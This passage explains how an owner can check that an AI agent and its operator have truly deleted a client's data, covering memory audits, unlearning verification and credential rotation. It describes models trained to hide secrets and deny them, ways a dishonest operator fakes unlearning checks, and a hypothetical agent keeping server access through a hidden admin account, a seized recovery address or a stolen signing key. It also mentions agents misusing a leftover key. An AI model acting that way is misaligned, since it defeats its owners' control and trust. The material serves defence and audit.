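If an agent produces a random five-digit code after deleting it, coincidence is a poor explanation. Many secrets are easier to guess than that. An agent that has deleted the retailer's records might still answer "Portugal" when asked where most customers live, just because the retailer's name is Portuguese. The control world shows how often an agent with no access to the secret gives the right answer. Saleh and colleagues subtract one rate from the other:

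ΔRec = Rec(exposed, then deleted) − Rec(never exposed)

In *Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?*, Ramesh (2026) asked a model 18 questions, 200 times each, about facts that an edit was meant to remove from its memory. The exact deleted phrase appeared at least once for three of the questions. A memory that had never contained the facts produced the phrase for the same three questions, so ΔRec was zero. Without that comparison, the result would have looked like a leak.

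BEMULA uses a different control, in which the user discloses the fact and never asks for its deletion. This identifies systems that appear to forget because they never stored the fact. A thorough audit would need both controls. AfterDeleteBench has no agent that saw the secret and kept it, so it cannot measure how much of the normally available information the deletion removed.

The scoring can also hide leaks. In AfterDeleteBench, the original instructions asked the model to put its answer inside a nested field, but the scoring program read only the outer field. The models Mistral and Phi-3 therefore scored zero on a set of 104 trials, although their raw replies contained the secret in 77 and 78 of them. When the instructions matched the scoring program, their scores rose to 72% and 75%. Saleh and colleagues found this only because they had saved the raw replies in a later run. An auditor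 who keeps only the scores cannot tell such a zero from successful deletion.

### An audit of commercial assistants

Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026), in *FORGETMENOT*, tested five commercial services from the outside in June and July 2026. They invented two people with 83 personal attributes each, ranging from blood type to immigration status, and revealed these to each assistant in the course of ordinary tasks. In a second version, the user pasted in text that happened to contain phrases such as "remember this". The experimenters then deleted all chats and saved memories, waited 48 hours in case deletion took time to spread through the company's systems, and asked about each attribute. Direct questions took the form "Do you remember my ...?" Adversarial ones used urgency, invented scenarios or tasks that needed the information. The figures are the percentage of replies that disclosed the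 correct attribute after complete deletion:

| Assistant | Ordinary chats, direct questions | Ordinary chats, adversarial questions | Pasted text, direct questions | Pasted text, adversarial questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 26.7 | 6.4 | 28.3 | 9.9 |
| Gemini | 0.0 | 2.9 | 7.9 | 3.9 |
| Copilot | 23.8 | 13.7 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| Claude | 0.6 | 0.3 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| Replika | 13.4 | 12.1 | 17.8 | 18.2 |

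Gemini's zero applies to only one of the four conditions. It disclosed attributes in the other three, so Jarin and colleagues conclude that none of the five was free of leakage.

I̶t is less clear how much of this is memory.

The experimenters chose rare values to make lucky guesses unlikely, but an assistant can still guess an attribute such as gender or marital status, and they had no matched accounts that had never received the facts. Guessing can't explain everything, since ChatGPT disclosed a diagnosis of ulcerative colitis and the approval of a work visa. Copilot's results are the strangest, because it had stored more attributes from the pasted text than from the ordinary chats, yet leaked far fewer of them after deletion. Perhaps deletion took effect in only one set of accounts, or Microsoft changed the service between tests. A matched account would have helped to separate these possibilities.

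In the audit, the experimenters deleted the chats first and the saved memories last. For direct questions after ordinary chats, deleting the saved memories cut Claude's rate from 10.1% to 0.6%, but ChatGPT's only from 35.0% to 26.7% and Copilot's only from 24.8% to 23.8%.

Owners also can't rely on the screen that lists what an assistant has saved. After the ordinary chats, Gemini and Copilot listed nothing, but direct questions showed that they had retained 30% and 35% of the attributes, respectively. The audit covered free accounts and two invented people, so the exact rates may not apply to a company's paid agent. But it shows that using every available delete button may not delete everything.

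### Removing an exchange from the model's working state

An operator that keeps a long run going also has to clean the cache, which holds a key and a value for each piece of text. The model uses these numbers to find and draw on earlier passages when it processes later text. Ramesh recorded which keys and values came from which exchange in Google's Gemma 3 model, and added a gate that could exclude one exchange's entries. The gate did not change the transcript or any logs.

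In one test conversation, the user gave a mortgage approval of $350,000 and later updated it to $400,000. When told to forget the update, the model still answered $400,000. After the exclusion it answered $350,000, as did a fresh run on the conversation without the later exchange. Across 96 conversations, the model disclosed the deleted answer in 54 when only told to forget it, in 15 after the exclusion and in 13 after a fresh run. Those 13 presumably came from guesses or from the remaining text. The gap between 15 and 13 is too small to show that the two methods differ, but the test was also too small to show that they are equivalent.

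A more sensitive attack did find a difference. It used the probabilities the model assigned to possible answers to judge whether a memory had once contained a particular record. Its success was measured by AUC, which is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination. The AUC was between 0.53 and 0.73 for each of the 16 records individually, but only 0.517 when all the records were pooled. Pooling probably hid the difference because the attack's scores were on different scales for different records. The signal probably remained because the model had computed the later keys and values while the deleted exchange was still in its context, so excluding the exchange's own entries did not remove its influence on the later ones.

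In a timing test, the exclusion and a fresh run of the modified model each took about 25 seconds, while a fresh run of the original model took 0.7 seconds. For an honest operator, rerunning the model on the cleaned transcript looks like the better choice.

Even a fresh run falls short of the leave-no-trace standard, because it rereads whatever the agent wrote later, including any summary that repeats the code. The replay that Yao and colleagues used went further by also regenerating the agent's later steps.

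### Tracking everything derived from a record

One remedy is to record what came from what. Ohrimenko calls a message tainted by an earlier one if the earlier one was in the model's context when the model wrote it, or was in the context of something that was, and so on back through any number of steps. The set to delete for a message m is then

Dep(m) = {m} ∪ Dep(m′) for every m′ written with m in its context

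For the console code, this set contains the message, the summary, the plan and the shared file. The file is included even though it does not contain the string 61947, because the rule depends on what the agent had in view when it wrote the file. The operator must also delete each item's embeddings.

Ohrimenko's system, DeLLM, stores these links as a graph and follows them when a deletion request arrives. In a test with 100 invented people, a model with ordinary memory still correctly answered 96% of questions about a fact the user had asked it to delete. With DeLLM the figure was 2.5%, close to the 1% for a model with no memory, and answers about other facts remained correct. Deleting messages by similarity of meaning matched DeLLM's deletion rate only by removing so many messages that accuracy on the facts the user wanted to keep fell to about 26%.

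The main drawback of tracking is that it leads to deleting a lot of harmless material. In most chat systems, the model sees the previous exchange when it writes each reply, so every message counts as influenced by the one before it, and deleting one means deleting everything after it. DeLLM avoids this by showing the model at most five relevant earlier messages. That made it slightly less accurate on one recall test and more accurate on another.

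Tracking also works only if the graph is complete. Saleh and colleagues recovered no secrets after deleting or rebuilding every summary linked to the deleted record, but their experiment had a perfect log of the links. In the migration, the second agent might copy the shared file into a folder that the tracker does not cover. The retailer might also mention the code in two separate messages, and no graph of what the agent read would connect the two. Ohrimenko leaves tool calls, which make up much of an agent's work, to future research.

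### Destroying the keys

With tracking, the operator knows what to delete but still has to find each copy, including those in backups. Encrypting a record can make that search unnecessary, because once the operator destroys the key, every encrypted copy becomes unreadable wherever it is.

Giving each record its own key isn't enough. When Ameur and colleagues destroyed only the keys to the original messages, an attacker could still recover 67 of the 71 secrets, because the model's notes had keys of their own. Their system, LinEra, therefore makes the key to each note depend on the keys to everything the model had in view when it wrote the note:

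k(note) = H(k(parent 1), k(parent 2), …, r(note))

H is a one-way function, and r(note) is a value that the system computes from a master key. The key to Monday's summary depends on the key to Monday's message, and the key to Tuesday's plan depends on the key to the summary. Once the message's key is gone, nobody can compute the keys to the summary or the plan.

The system must be able to discard one record's key while keeping the rest, so it arranges the values in a binary tree. Hashing a node in one of two ways gives its left or right child, and each leaf belongs to one record. With eight records numbered 000 to 111, the system forgets record 101 by discarding the root and keeping only nodes 0, 11 and 100. It can compute the other seven leaves from these nodes, but not 101, because hashing works only downwards. With LinEra's 32-bit numbers, forgetting a record adds at most 32 nodes to the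 stored key.

An attacker who obtained every file and the current keys recovered none of the 71 secrets. The price was the loss of many other notes. If the operator forgets a random fraction p of messages, a note that draws on f messages survives with probability of about

(1 − p)^f

If each message has a 1% chance of being forgotten, a note that draws on 4 messages survives 96% of the time, and one that draws on 180 survives 16%. In the experiment, forgetting 1% of messages destroyed 73.0% of notes when the model summarised whole sessions with earlier summaries in view, but only 3.8% when it wrote from four messages at a time. The session-based agent's question-answering score fell from 27.8 to 13.8. Rewriting the lost notes from the surviving messages took 19 minutes and restored the score to 27.9.

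LinEra assumes that it can see everything that enters the model's context. When Ameur and colleagues tried recording only the three most similar items as parents, far fewer notes were lost, but the topics of 13 secrets leaked. LinEra also assumes that the agent saves nothing in plain text outside the encrypted store, so Wednesday's shared file would have to be inside it. Finally, it assumes that no earlier copy of the master key survives, because a routine backup made on Monday night could be used to decrypt everything that the operator believed it had erased on Friday.

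Ameur and colleagues go too far in suggesting that an operator could show that no key to the forgotten data exists anywhere, because someone can copy the master key itself. Destroying keys still helps an honest operator a great deal, since they only have to control every copy of one small key instead of finding every copy of the data. It doesn't help a verifier who doubts the operator's honesty, unless the key is held in special hardware that prevents it from being copied out.

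The users in these experiments wanted to remove a single fact and keep the rest. The retailer has one advantage over them because it wants the agent to lose the whole job at the end of the week. The operator could give the job its own store and master key at the start and destroy both on Friday, without working out which note came from which message. The operator would still have to track anything that left the store during the week, such as a general lesson the agent saved for other clients or a transcript the operator added to its training data.

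## Information learned in a model's weights

The model's weights remain after the operator has cleared every note, file and cache from the migration. An ordinary run doesn't change the weights, so they contain information from the job only if the operator has trained the model on it.

An operator may save transcripts of its agents' work and train a later model on them. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) describes a pipeline that does this with a coding agent's records of its work on software projects. An operator could also update the weights during the job, most likely in a small adapter, so that the agent improves as it works. Both methods require a training step, so a verifier should begin by asking for the operator's training records.

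### When a password sticks

Training on a transcript does not always make a model memorise its contents. Operators usually fine-tune a model to predict only the agent's own words, so the model reads the user's messages and the output of commands but does not learn to predict them. The migration password probably appears in both parts of the transcript, first in the output of a command and then in the agent's login command, which the model would be trained to predict.

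In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) planted random four-digit codes in fine-tuning data and trained models to write them out. In one version the code was visible in the input, so the model only had to copy it. In another they blanked it out, so the model had to memorise it. They then hid the codes and tested what GPT-OSS-20B remembered. It had retained almost nothing of the visible codes after 64 repetitions, but it typically ranked a blanked-out code first among all 10,000 possibilities after only 16 repetitions.

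This result makes careless redaction risky. Suppose the operator removes the password from the command output before training but overlooks it in the login command. The model then has to memorise the password to predict it, so the redaction may do more harm than leaving the transcript unchanged. Splitting a long transcript could have the same effect if the password's source and its use end up in different pieces. Schwarzschild and colleagues did not test agent transcripts, but the mechanism should be the same.

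### The exposure of a planted secret

Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, introduced a measure of memorisation called exposure. The tester plants a random secret in the training data, trains the model, and ranks the planted secret against every other secret that could have been planted, from the most to the least probable according to the model. Then

exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the planted secret)

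In their example, the planted sentence was "The random number is 281265017". There are a billion nine-digit candidates, and the trained model ranked the planted one first. Since log₂(1) is zero, the exposure was log₂(1,000,000,000), or about 30 bits. The second-ranked number differed by one digit, and the model gave it about one-fifteenth the probability. If the planted number had ranked 1,000th, its exposure would have been about 20 bits.

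A high score is close to proof of retention, because a model that never saw the number is equally likely to give it any rank. The chance of reaching x bits by luck is therefore

Pr[exposure ≥ x] ≈ 2^(−x)

which is about one in a million for 20 bits and one in a billion for 30. This holds only if the secret is random and the tester hides it from the model during the test. It doesn't work for facts with few possible values. For a yes-or-no fact the maximum exposure is one bit, and a model that knows nothing reaches it half the time.

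We can conclude much less from a low score, because it applies to one secret, one prompt and one training run. Schwarzschild and colleagues repeated each code eight times at a constant learning rate. The median exposure was 3.7 bits when the repetitions came in the first fifth of training and 13.3 bits, the maximum for a four-digit code, when they came in the last fifth. Codes repeated four times rose from 3.4 bits to the maximum when the training data also contained other codes with more repetitions.

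Just asking the model for the secret is an even weaker test. In Carlini and colleagues' example, the most likely digit after "The random number is" was 0, although the planted number began with 2. Someone who let the model finish the sentence would have seen a wrong number and might have concluded that the model had memorised nothing.

The retailer could plant a secret by adding an invented customer with a random nine-digit account number to the 10,000 records. If a later model ranked that number first, that would be strong evidence that the operator had trained on the records. The operator might still have trained on every record even if the number ranked lower. When Carlini and colleagues tested Smart Compose, Google's system for completing sentences in emails, phrases planted 10,000 times among a billion training sequences reached an exposure of only 10 bits, and very rare phrases showed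 no sign of memorisation.

The retailer would also need the model's probabilities, which a commercial service may not reveal. *Practical Secrets Extraction against Black-box LLMs* (2026) describes how an attacker can manage without them by collecting the model's answers to many versions of a prompt and training a local model to imitate them. The attacker can then use the local model's probabilities to search for secrets such as access keys.

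### Exact and approximate unlearning

Suppose the operator did train on the transcript and now agrees to remove it. Unlearning means changing the model so that it behaves as if the transcript had never been in its training. Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Forgetting*, a survey of ways to verify unlearning, distinguish two standards. If A is the training procedure, D the full training data and F the part to forget, exact unlearning requires that

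new model ~ A(D without F)

Exact unlearning must produce a model with the same probability distribution as one trained from scratch on the remaining data. Approximate unlearning only has to produce a model whose weights or behaviour are close to those of the retrained model.

One exact way to remove a client's information from a model's weights is to retrain the model from scratch without that client's data, but for a large model this is too expensive to justify over a $500 job. A cheaper exact method splits the training data into separate parts and trains a submodel on each, so that only the submodel trained on the client's data needs retraining. Similarly, if the client's data was used only to train a separate adapter, deleting the adapter removes what was learned from it.

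Approximate methods alter the existing weights. Amnesiac unlearning, for example, records how much each batch of training data changed the weights and later subtracts the changes caused by the unwanted data. Some of that data's influence remains, because later changes depended on weights it had already shifted.

### Why the finished model cannot settle the question

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argued in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that different training data can produce the same weights. By their argument, an auditor could not tell from the new weights whether the retailer's records had gone into them.

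The argument starts from how models learn. At each step, training takes a small batch of records, works out how each would change the weights, and applies the average change. In a model with a single weight, suppose the retailer's record would raise the weight by 5 and another client's record would lower it by 1, so the batch raises it by 2. Two unrelated records that would raise it by 1 and by 3 also raise it by 2. An operator could train on the first batch and write the second in its log, and the weights would match those the logged batch would have produced.

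Thudi and colleagues call this forging. They showed experimentally that it works on standard models and datasets, within the small error a verifier has to tolerate because different hardware rounds numbers differently. An operator could thus claim to have unlearned a record without changing the model. Thudi and colleagues concluded that only the process of unlearning can be audited.

Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025) replied in *The Measure of Deception* that forging is harder than it sounds. They proved that data points able to imitate a given record's effect are extremely rare, so a random draw would almost never find one, and false claims should in principle be detectable. This weakens the argument but doesn't defeat it, because a forger can search instead of drawing at random, and a dataset with many similar customers may already contain good substitutes.

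Exposure can use a finished model to show that a secret influenced its training, but not that the model was trained without the secret, so it does not contradict Thudi and colleagues. If a model ranks a random nine-digit number first, the number must have influenced its training somehow, even if only through the choice of batches. A model that ranks the number 400 millionth could have been trained with or without it.

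### Proving that the removal took place

If the finished model can't settle the question, the verifier has to check the process. Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues (2022), in *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning*, designed a protocol for this that uses cryptographic proofs. Such a proof shows that a computation ran correctly, and it can do so without revealing the private data involved. The protocol works as follows:

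1. The operator publishes hashes of its model and training data, which commit it to both without revealing them.
2. After each round of training, it proves that the new model came from running an agreed program on the committed data.
3. When an owner asks for a record's removal, the operator runs an agreed unlearning program, proves that it did so, and adds the record's hash to a list of deleted records. The owner receives a proof that the record is on the list.
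4. Every later proof must also show that no record on the list has returned to the training data.

The models in their experiments were tiny:

| Model | Training records | Time to prove training | Time to check the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 100 | 4 min 33 s | 1 min 36 s |
| Neural network, 2 hidden neurons | 100 | 9 min 50 s | 3 min 34 s |
| Neural network, 4 hidden neurons | 100 | 24 min 16 s | 6 min 42 s |

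For linear regression, proving that 10 of 100 records had been removed took almost five minutes with full retraining and 53 seconds with the fastest approximate method.

Researchers have since applied proofs to language models, mainly to adapters. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) calls adapters the natural starting point, because the large base model stays fixed. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports 17 seconds of proving per training step for a small adapter and 31 for a larger one, while a laptop can check the final proof in under a fifth of a second. At 17 seconds a step, 10,000 steps would take about two days to prove, which might be acceptable for an adapter trained on one client's work.

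Proving the full training of a large model still takes too much computation to be practical, according to *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026). The paper's method instead proves how well a finished model predicts text an auditor has chosen. This took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, counting only the operations the proof covered. The proof doesn't show what the model learned from, but an auditor could perhaps use the method to measure exposure without seeing the weights, because exposure depends on this kind of prediction score.

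Even a perfect proof of removal shows only that the operator has produced a model without the retailer's data. The operator can still keep the old model, since weights are a file like any other. Eisenhofer and colleagues treat erasing the data itself and proving that the service runs the latest model as problems separate from proving removal. They also acknowledge that a dishonest operator could add the same record again under a new customer's name.

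### How a dishonest operator passes the checks

By 2024, verifiers had two main ways to check whether a model had unlearned data. In a backdoor check, the data owner deliberately mislabels some of its records so that a model trained on them makes a distinctive mistake, which should disappear after unlearning. In a reproducing check, the operator hands over a log of its retraining and the verifier repeats the steps. *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) showed that a dishonest operator can pass both checks and still keep much of what the model learned from the deleted data.

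Their cheat does retrain the model without the owner's records. Whenever the original training used one of those records, the operator substitutes the most similar remaining record in the same category, or searches for a batch with nearly the same effect on the weights as the original. Every step in the log is genuine, so the verifier can reproduce it exactly. A cryptographic proof would not expose the cheat either, because the operator runs the agreed program on permitted data and manipulates only the choice of batches.

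*zkUnlearner* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) therefore requires the operator to choose its batches using randomness that anyone can verify. The operator then can't pick convenient batches, but it can still benefit if the remaining data contains a near-duplicate of the deleted record, so the paper adds a proof meant to flag such duplicates.

The substitution cheat is a greater risk to the retailer's customer records than to its password. Another shop's customers may have similar ages, addresses and buying habits, so the model could learn many of the same patterns from their records, whereas it would not learn a random password from any other client's records.

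Xue and colleagues divide the checks into behavioural checks of a model's answers and parametric checks of its weights or quantities computed from them. They point out that the same model can pass one check and fail another. An operator that chooses its own check can therefore report only the favourable result, so the retailer should specify the check before the job starts.

Operators can also fake the model's answers. *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (Zhou, Zhu and Liu, November 2026) tests two ways of doing this with image classifiers. The first retrains only the model's last layer, so that the model appears confused about a category it still recognises internally. The second leaves the model unchanged and puts a filter in front of it. When someone submits a supposedly forgotten image, the filter returns an answer borrowed from an image that was never in the training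 data. These fakes passed checks based on answers about 97% of the time.

Zhou and colleagues propose comparing the internal activity of the old and new models instead. Their check tests whether activity has changed more for the forgotten images than for similar images the model was meant to retain. At least two of four measures must show the difference. The check rejected more than 99% of the fakes, and its average accuracy on unlearning claims was about 95% or better. But the verifier needs access to both models in a system that reports their activity faithfully, and the check doesn't establish that the submitted model is the one customers use.

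### Asking the model whether it has forgotten

The retailer could ask the model whether it still has the password. If the model stated the password correctly, that would be strong evidence of retention, unless the question had revealed it. A denial would be much weaker evidence that the password was gone, because a model can deny having information that it uses.

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use secrets while concealing them. One model gave hints about a secret word without ever saying it. Another followed encoded instructions but would not reveal them. A third gave advice suited to a user of a particular sex while denying that it knew the user's sex. Each model could use its secret about as well as a model that had the secret in its prompt. The researchers then tried to extract the secrets, and had a smaller model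 guess each one from the results.

The best methods needed no access to the model's internals. The tester either writes the beginning of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and lets the model continue, or has the model write the user's next message. With these methods, the smaller model guessed the instruction or the user's sex more than 90% of the time. Almost nothing revealed the secret word, because training had strongly suppressed that particular word, although asking in another language helped.

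Reading the models' internal activity also improved the guesses, but by less. A model can refuse a direct question without calling up the secret internally, which leaves nothing to read. Cywiński and colleagues caution that their secrets were simple and came from a single round of fine-tuning, so secrets from more complicated training may be harder to find. The guesser also knew what kind of secret to look for, and random guesses about a person's sex are right about half the time.

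In later results, internal methods have a clearer advantage when a model lies confidently. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) had one model conceal answers it knew. As the model grew more confident in its false answers, the AUC of a detector that used only its outputs fell from 0.99 to 0.68, where 0.5 is guessing, while that of a detector that read its internal activity stayed near 0.95. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) applies similar methods to Chinese models that censor certain topics, which is closer to real use than a secret planted for an experiment.

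All these methods are better at finding a secret than at showing that a model has none. A clean audit or a denial from the model is weak evidence if a model that had kept the password would produce the same result. A false denial may not be a lie, since the model has no reliable way to inspect its own weights.

### Bringing the facts back by retraining

A relearning test checks for information that a model still holds but doesn't reveal when questioned. The tester briefly trains the supposedly cleaned model and sees whether the deleted facts return. If the training data contains those facts, the result is ambiguous, because the model may have learned them from that data. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoided this problem by retraining on some of the deleted facts and testing on others that could not be inferred from them.

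For the migration, a tester could retrain the model on the dates of birth of 5,000 customers and then ask for those of the other 5,000. A model that had never seen the records would do no better than chance on the second group. Deeb and Roger (2024) found that retraining recovered 88% of the accuracy models had before unlearning, so the methods of the time had mostly hidden the information rather than removed it. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) almost completely restored the performance of two unlearned models by training them on unrelated data.

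Newer methods have not solved the problem. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), modest retraining raised accuracy on supposedly forgotten biology and hacking questions by 27 percentage points for one common unlearning method and 30 for a variant of it. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) suggests that knowledge returns because unlearning mostly alters the dominant patterns in a model's internal activity and leaves the minor ones almost unchanged. Retraining easily reverses changes to the dominant patterns. The paper's proposed method targets the minor patterns and reduces recovery.

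An operator can restore deleted information by accident. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that deleted facts can return after training on harmless examples that have the same format but concern different people or things. For example, an operator that removed a retailer's records from a model and then fine-tuned it on another shop's customer table might bring some of those records back.

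Testing a model only with questions can miss information that remains in its weights. In *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026), a model that had undergone unlearning answered 27% of multiple-choice biology questions correctly, close to guessing. Two attacks that only sent it text recovered nothing, but an attack that used the model's internals to search for an effective prompt raised the score to 62%. *Mitigating Private Data Leakage in LLMs with Whiteout* (2026) replaces private facts with invented ones instead of teaching the model to refuse, and none of its attempts to extract the real facts by questioning succeeded. That is encouraging for a service whose users can only send it text, but the operator has the weights and could try attacks that use the model's internals.

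A failed relearning test is also weak evidence of removal. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) found that retraining in steps that are too small recovers nothing from any model, and that steps that are too large wreck the model. The *TRIAGE* study found that some models seemed to resist relearning only because unlearning had already ruined their general abilities. A tester should therefore confirm that the same procedure recovers facts from a model known to contain hidden ones before drawing any conclusion from a failed test.

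## Replacing secrets so that a kept copy is useless

Once the retailer has rotated the administrator password, it needs to know only whether any system still accepts the old one, not whether the agent remembers it.

Hugging Face rotated credentials after the July 2026 intrusion. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on another company's service. OpenAI reports that Hugging Face had already rotated two of these credentials, so those copies were useless.

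### Trying the old password

The retailer checks a rotation by trying to log in with the old password, which the server should refuse. The result comes from the retailer's own server, so the argument that deletion cannot be proved doesn't apply. The agent and its operator can't influence the result unless the agent has tampered with the login program.

Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of check on a large scale in *Keys on Doormats*. They searched about 10 million websites for exposed API keys, the passwords that programs use to log in to online services, and tried the candidates on the 14 services concerned. For Amazon's cloud, they called a function that only reports which account a key belongs to, and they looked only at whether the call succeeded. They found 1,748 working keys.

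A refusal doesn't prove that the old password has stopped working, however. Demir and colleagues think three services blocked their internet address during later checks, which would make a working key look invalid. The retailer should therefore try the new password from the same machine. If the server accepts the new password and refuses the old one, a blocked address can't be the reason for the refusal. The retailer should also repeat the test after any repair, because restoring the server from Monday's backup could restore Monday's password.

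### The order of a rotation

A sound rotation has five steps:

1. List every secret the agent could have read.
2. Start with the secrets that let their holder read or create other secrets.
3. Issue the new credentials over a channel the agent cannot read.
4. Revoke the old credentials, along with every session and token obtained with them.
5. Present each old credential to every system that used to accept it.

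The list should cover everything the agent could have read, which may be much more than it used. Demir and colleagues found 119 working keys for GitHub, a site where developers store code. Together the keys gave access to 9,720 code repositories, and one key alone gave access to 3,496. CISA (2025), the US cybersecurity agency, warns that credentials written into scripts and templates are hard to discover and can allow access for a long time. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* found that about 28% of leaks originated entirely outside code repositories, in places such as workplace chats and support tickets.

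It is better to make this list before anything goes wrong. *Recommendation for Key Management* (Barker and Barker, 2025), official US guidance on cryptographic keys, recommends a written recovery plan that includes the location of every key. NIST, the US standards institute that publishes the guidance, lists this revision as a draft on its *Key Management* page. An owner without a complete list can replace more secrets than it thinks it needs to. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company replaced the credentials it knew the intruder had reached, then began replacing others as a precaution and advised its users to replace theirs.

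The retailer can rotate a secret without finding every copy of it. On 6,943 machines compromised in one malware campaign, GitGuardian counted 294,842 occurrences of 33,185 different secrets, or about nine per secret. Deleting a secret would require finding all of its copies, but to rotate it, the owner only has to update the copies that its own programs depend on. The other copies then stop working.

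The order in which secrets are replaced matters because some secrets give access to others. Demir and colleagues found that one large international bank had exposed an Amazon key with full access to the service that stored the bank's other secrets. Until the bank revoked that key, anyone who had it could have read each replacement password as soon as the bank saved it.

Something similar may have happened to Trivy, a security scanner maintained by Aqua Security. In late February 2026, attackers stole a privileged token from the project's automated build system. The Trivy team disclosed the theft on 1 March and then rotated its credentials, but on 19 March the attackers published a version of the scanner that stole its users' credentials. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-33634* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, the team had not revoked all the old credentials at once. The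 rotation took a few days, during which the attackers could have used an old credential that still worked to steal the new ones. Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) says only that the rotation was incomplete and left the attackers with working credentials. The attackers returned on 22 March.

For the migration, the safe channel can't be a mailbox, chat or settings file that the agent has been able to read. The new server can't be used either until someone has checked it, because the agent set it up and may have left itself a way in. Barker and Barker prefer to replace keys automatically over a network because this restores service quickly, but they accept that some keys have to be delivered by hand. They also warn that spare keys prepared in advance may have leaked along with the originals.

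The new secret must also be independent of the old one. If the retailer changes "Harbour-October" to "Harbour-November", the agent may guess it. Barker and Barker forbid US federal systems from making a new key by modifying the old one, because anyone who has one key and knows the method can compute all the later ones.

Revoking everything at once can stop legitimate work, so owners sometimes leave an old credential valid for a while. Digital Watch's *OpenAI responds to TanStack supply chain cyber attack* reports that OpenAI revoked sessions and rotated credentials after malware stole a small number of them. As a precaution, OpenAI also replaced the certificates that identify its applications as genuine, but it scheduled the old ones to be revoked on 12 June 2026 and told Mac users to update before then. That delay may be reasonable for a certificate that probably never leaked, but the retailer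 should immediately revoke a password that the agent certainly has, even if this causes a short outage.

### A changed password and three ways back in

Suppose the retailer changes the administrator password and confirms that the server refuses the old one. The agent could still get back in if it has a session token, control of the recovery address, or a signing key.

When the agent logged in on Wednesday, the server gave it a session token so that it wouldn't have to enter the password again. NHI Management Group, which sells training in managing machine credentials, warns that such a session can stay valid after a password change until it expires or someone revokes it. At 5:01 the agent uses the session to create a second administrator account called "backup-service". If the retailer ends the session at 5:10, the agent can still log in, because the new account has its own password. To find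 that account, the retailer has to compare the current list of accounts with one from before the job.

On Tuesday, the agent might instead have changed the account's recovery address to a mailbox it controls. After the retailer sets a new password, the agent can click "forgot password", receive a link and set a password of its own. The retailer's new password therefore doesn't keep the agent out, and the retailer may be locked out of its own server.

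A signing key is even more powerful. In many systems, a server writes a short statement, such as "this user is an administrator until 6 p.m.", and signs it with a secret key. Other machines accept any statement with a valid signature instead of looking up each session in a list. An agent with the signing key can therefore write its own statements, as agents at OpenAI did on 19 July 2026 with a key left over from earlier activity. The retailer has to replace the signing key and make every machine reject the old one. This also logs out all its employees, but they can log in again.

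The test of the old password would have succeeded in all three cases. NHI Management Group recommends also rotating credentials that were issued with the exposed one or that share a path of trust with it, and checking for copies that scripts or other agents have saved.

### How long leaked secrets keep working

In practice, many owners never rotate. The keys that Demir and colleagues found had been public for an average of 12 months. The researchers emailed the owners, reached 1,727 websites, and then checked what happened:

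| | Before the emails | After 14 days | After 172 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keys still visible on a website | 1,405 | 706 | 1,019 |
| Keys the service still accepted | 1,175 | 865 | 660 |

The two rows start from different totals, probably because of the blocked addresses. Within two weeks, half the keys had disappeared from the websites, but the number that still worked had fallen by only 26%. Removing a key from a page does not disable copies that others have already made. Removal was also less permanent, since some keys reappeared, apparently by accident. Demir and colleagues suggest that some owners thought removal was enough, while others used the same key for several purposes and found it too much work to replace. Some keys may also have been harmless.

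GitGuardian followed secrets that it had confirmed as valid in 2022. Nearly 70% still worked in January 2025 and more than 64% in January 2026. For secrets that leaked in 2025, GitGuardian puts the share still valid at 77%. The company sells tools for finding leaked secrets, so it benefits if the problem looks large, but the university researchers' results also suggest that it is large. If the different years are comparable, most owners who replace a leaked secret do so within about a year, and those who haven't by then rarely do.

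Many of these owners may not have known about the leak, whereas the retailer knows it gave the agent a password. But even an owner that knows about a leak can be slow to respond. *CISA's Leaked Admin GitHub Token Remained Live 2 Days After Krebs Reported* recounts how CISA exposed credentials in a public repository. A journalist published the story on 18 May 2026, and the agency took the repository offline. It revoked an important GitHub key on 21 May, but other tokens still worked that day.

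### Credentials that expire by themselves

An owner that may forget to revoke a credential can issue one that expires. The server gives the agent a token that lasts 15 minutes and replaces it with a new one for as long as the job continues. At the end of the week the retailer stops issuing new tokens, and within 15 minutes every copy is useless, including copies in logs and backups that nobody has found. Any token the agent saved to its stored memory on Tuesday will already have expired.

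Kolhe (2026), in *AI Security*, argues for such credentials by citing the August 2025 breach of Drift, a marketing product with an AI chat agent that connects to its customers' other systems. Attackers stole the tokens for those connections, many issued months earlier, and exposed more than 700 organisations. Kolhe works on AI-agent products at Okta, which, like Microsoft, sells identity management. Microsoft recommends temporary privileges for agents and a shutdown procedure that actually invalidates their credentials, and it advises companies to test this procedure as they would any other feature.

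Short-lived tokens lose their benefit if the agent also holds a long-lived credential that it can exchange for new ones, because the retailer then has to revoke that credential. It is safer for the retailer's own system to decide on each renewal, or for a separate service to use the credential on the agent's behalf so that the agent never sees it.

Short lifetimes also don't protect data the agent has already read. At 100 records a second, it could copy all 10,000 customer records in under two minutes, well before a 15-minute token expired.

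### Secrets with no replacement

How much rotation helps depends on what the agent kept:

| What the agent kept | What the owner can do | What the kept copy is still good for |
|---|---|---|
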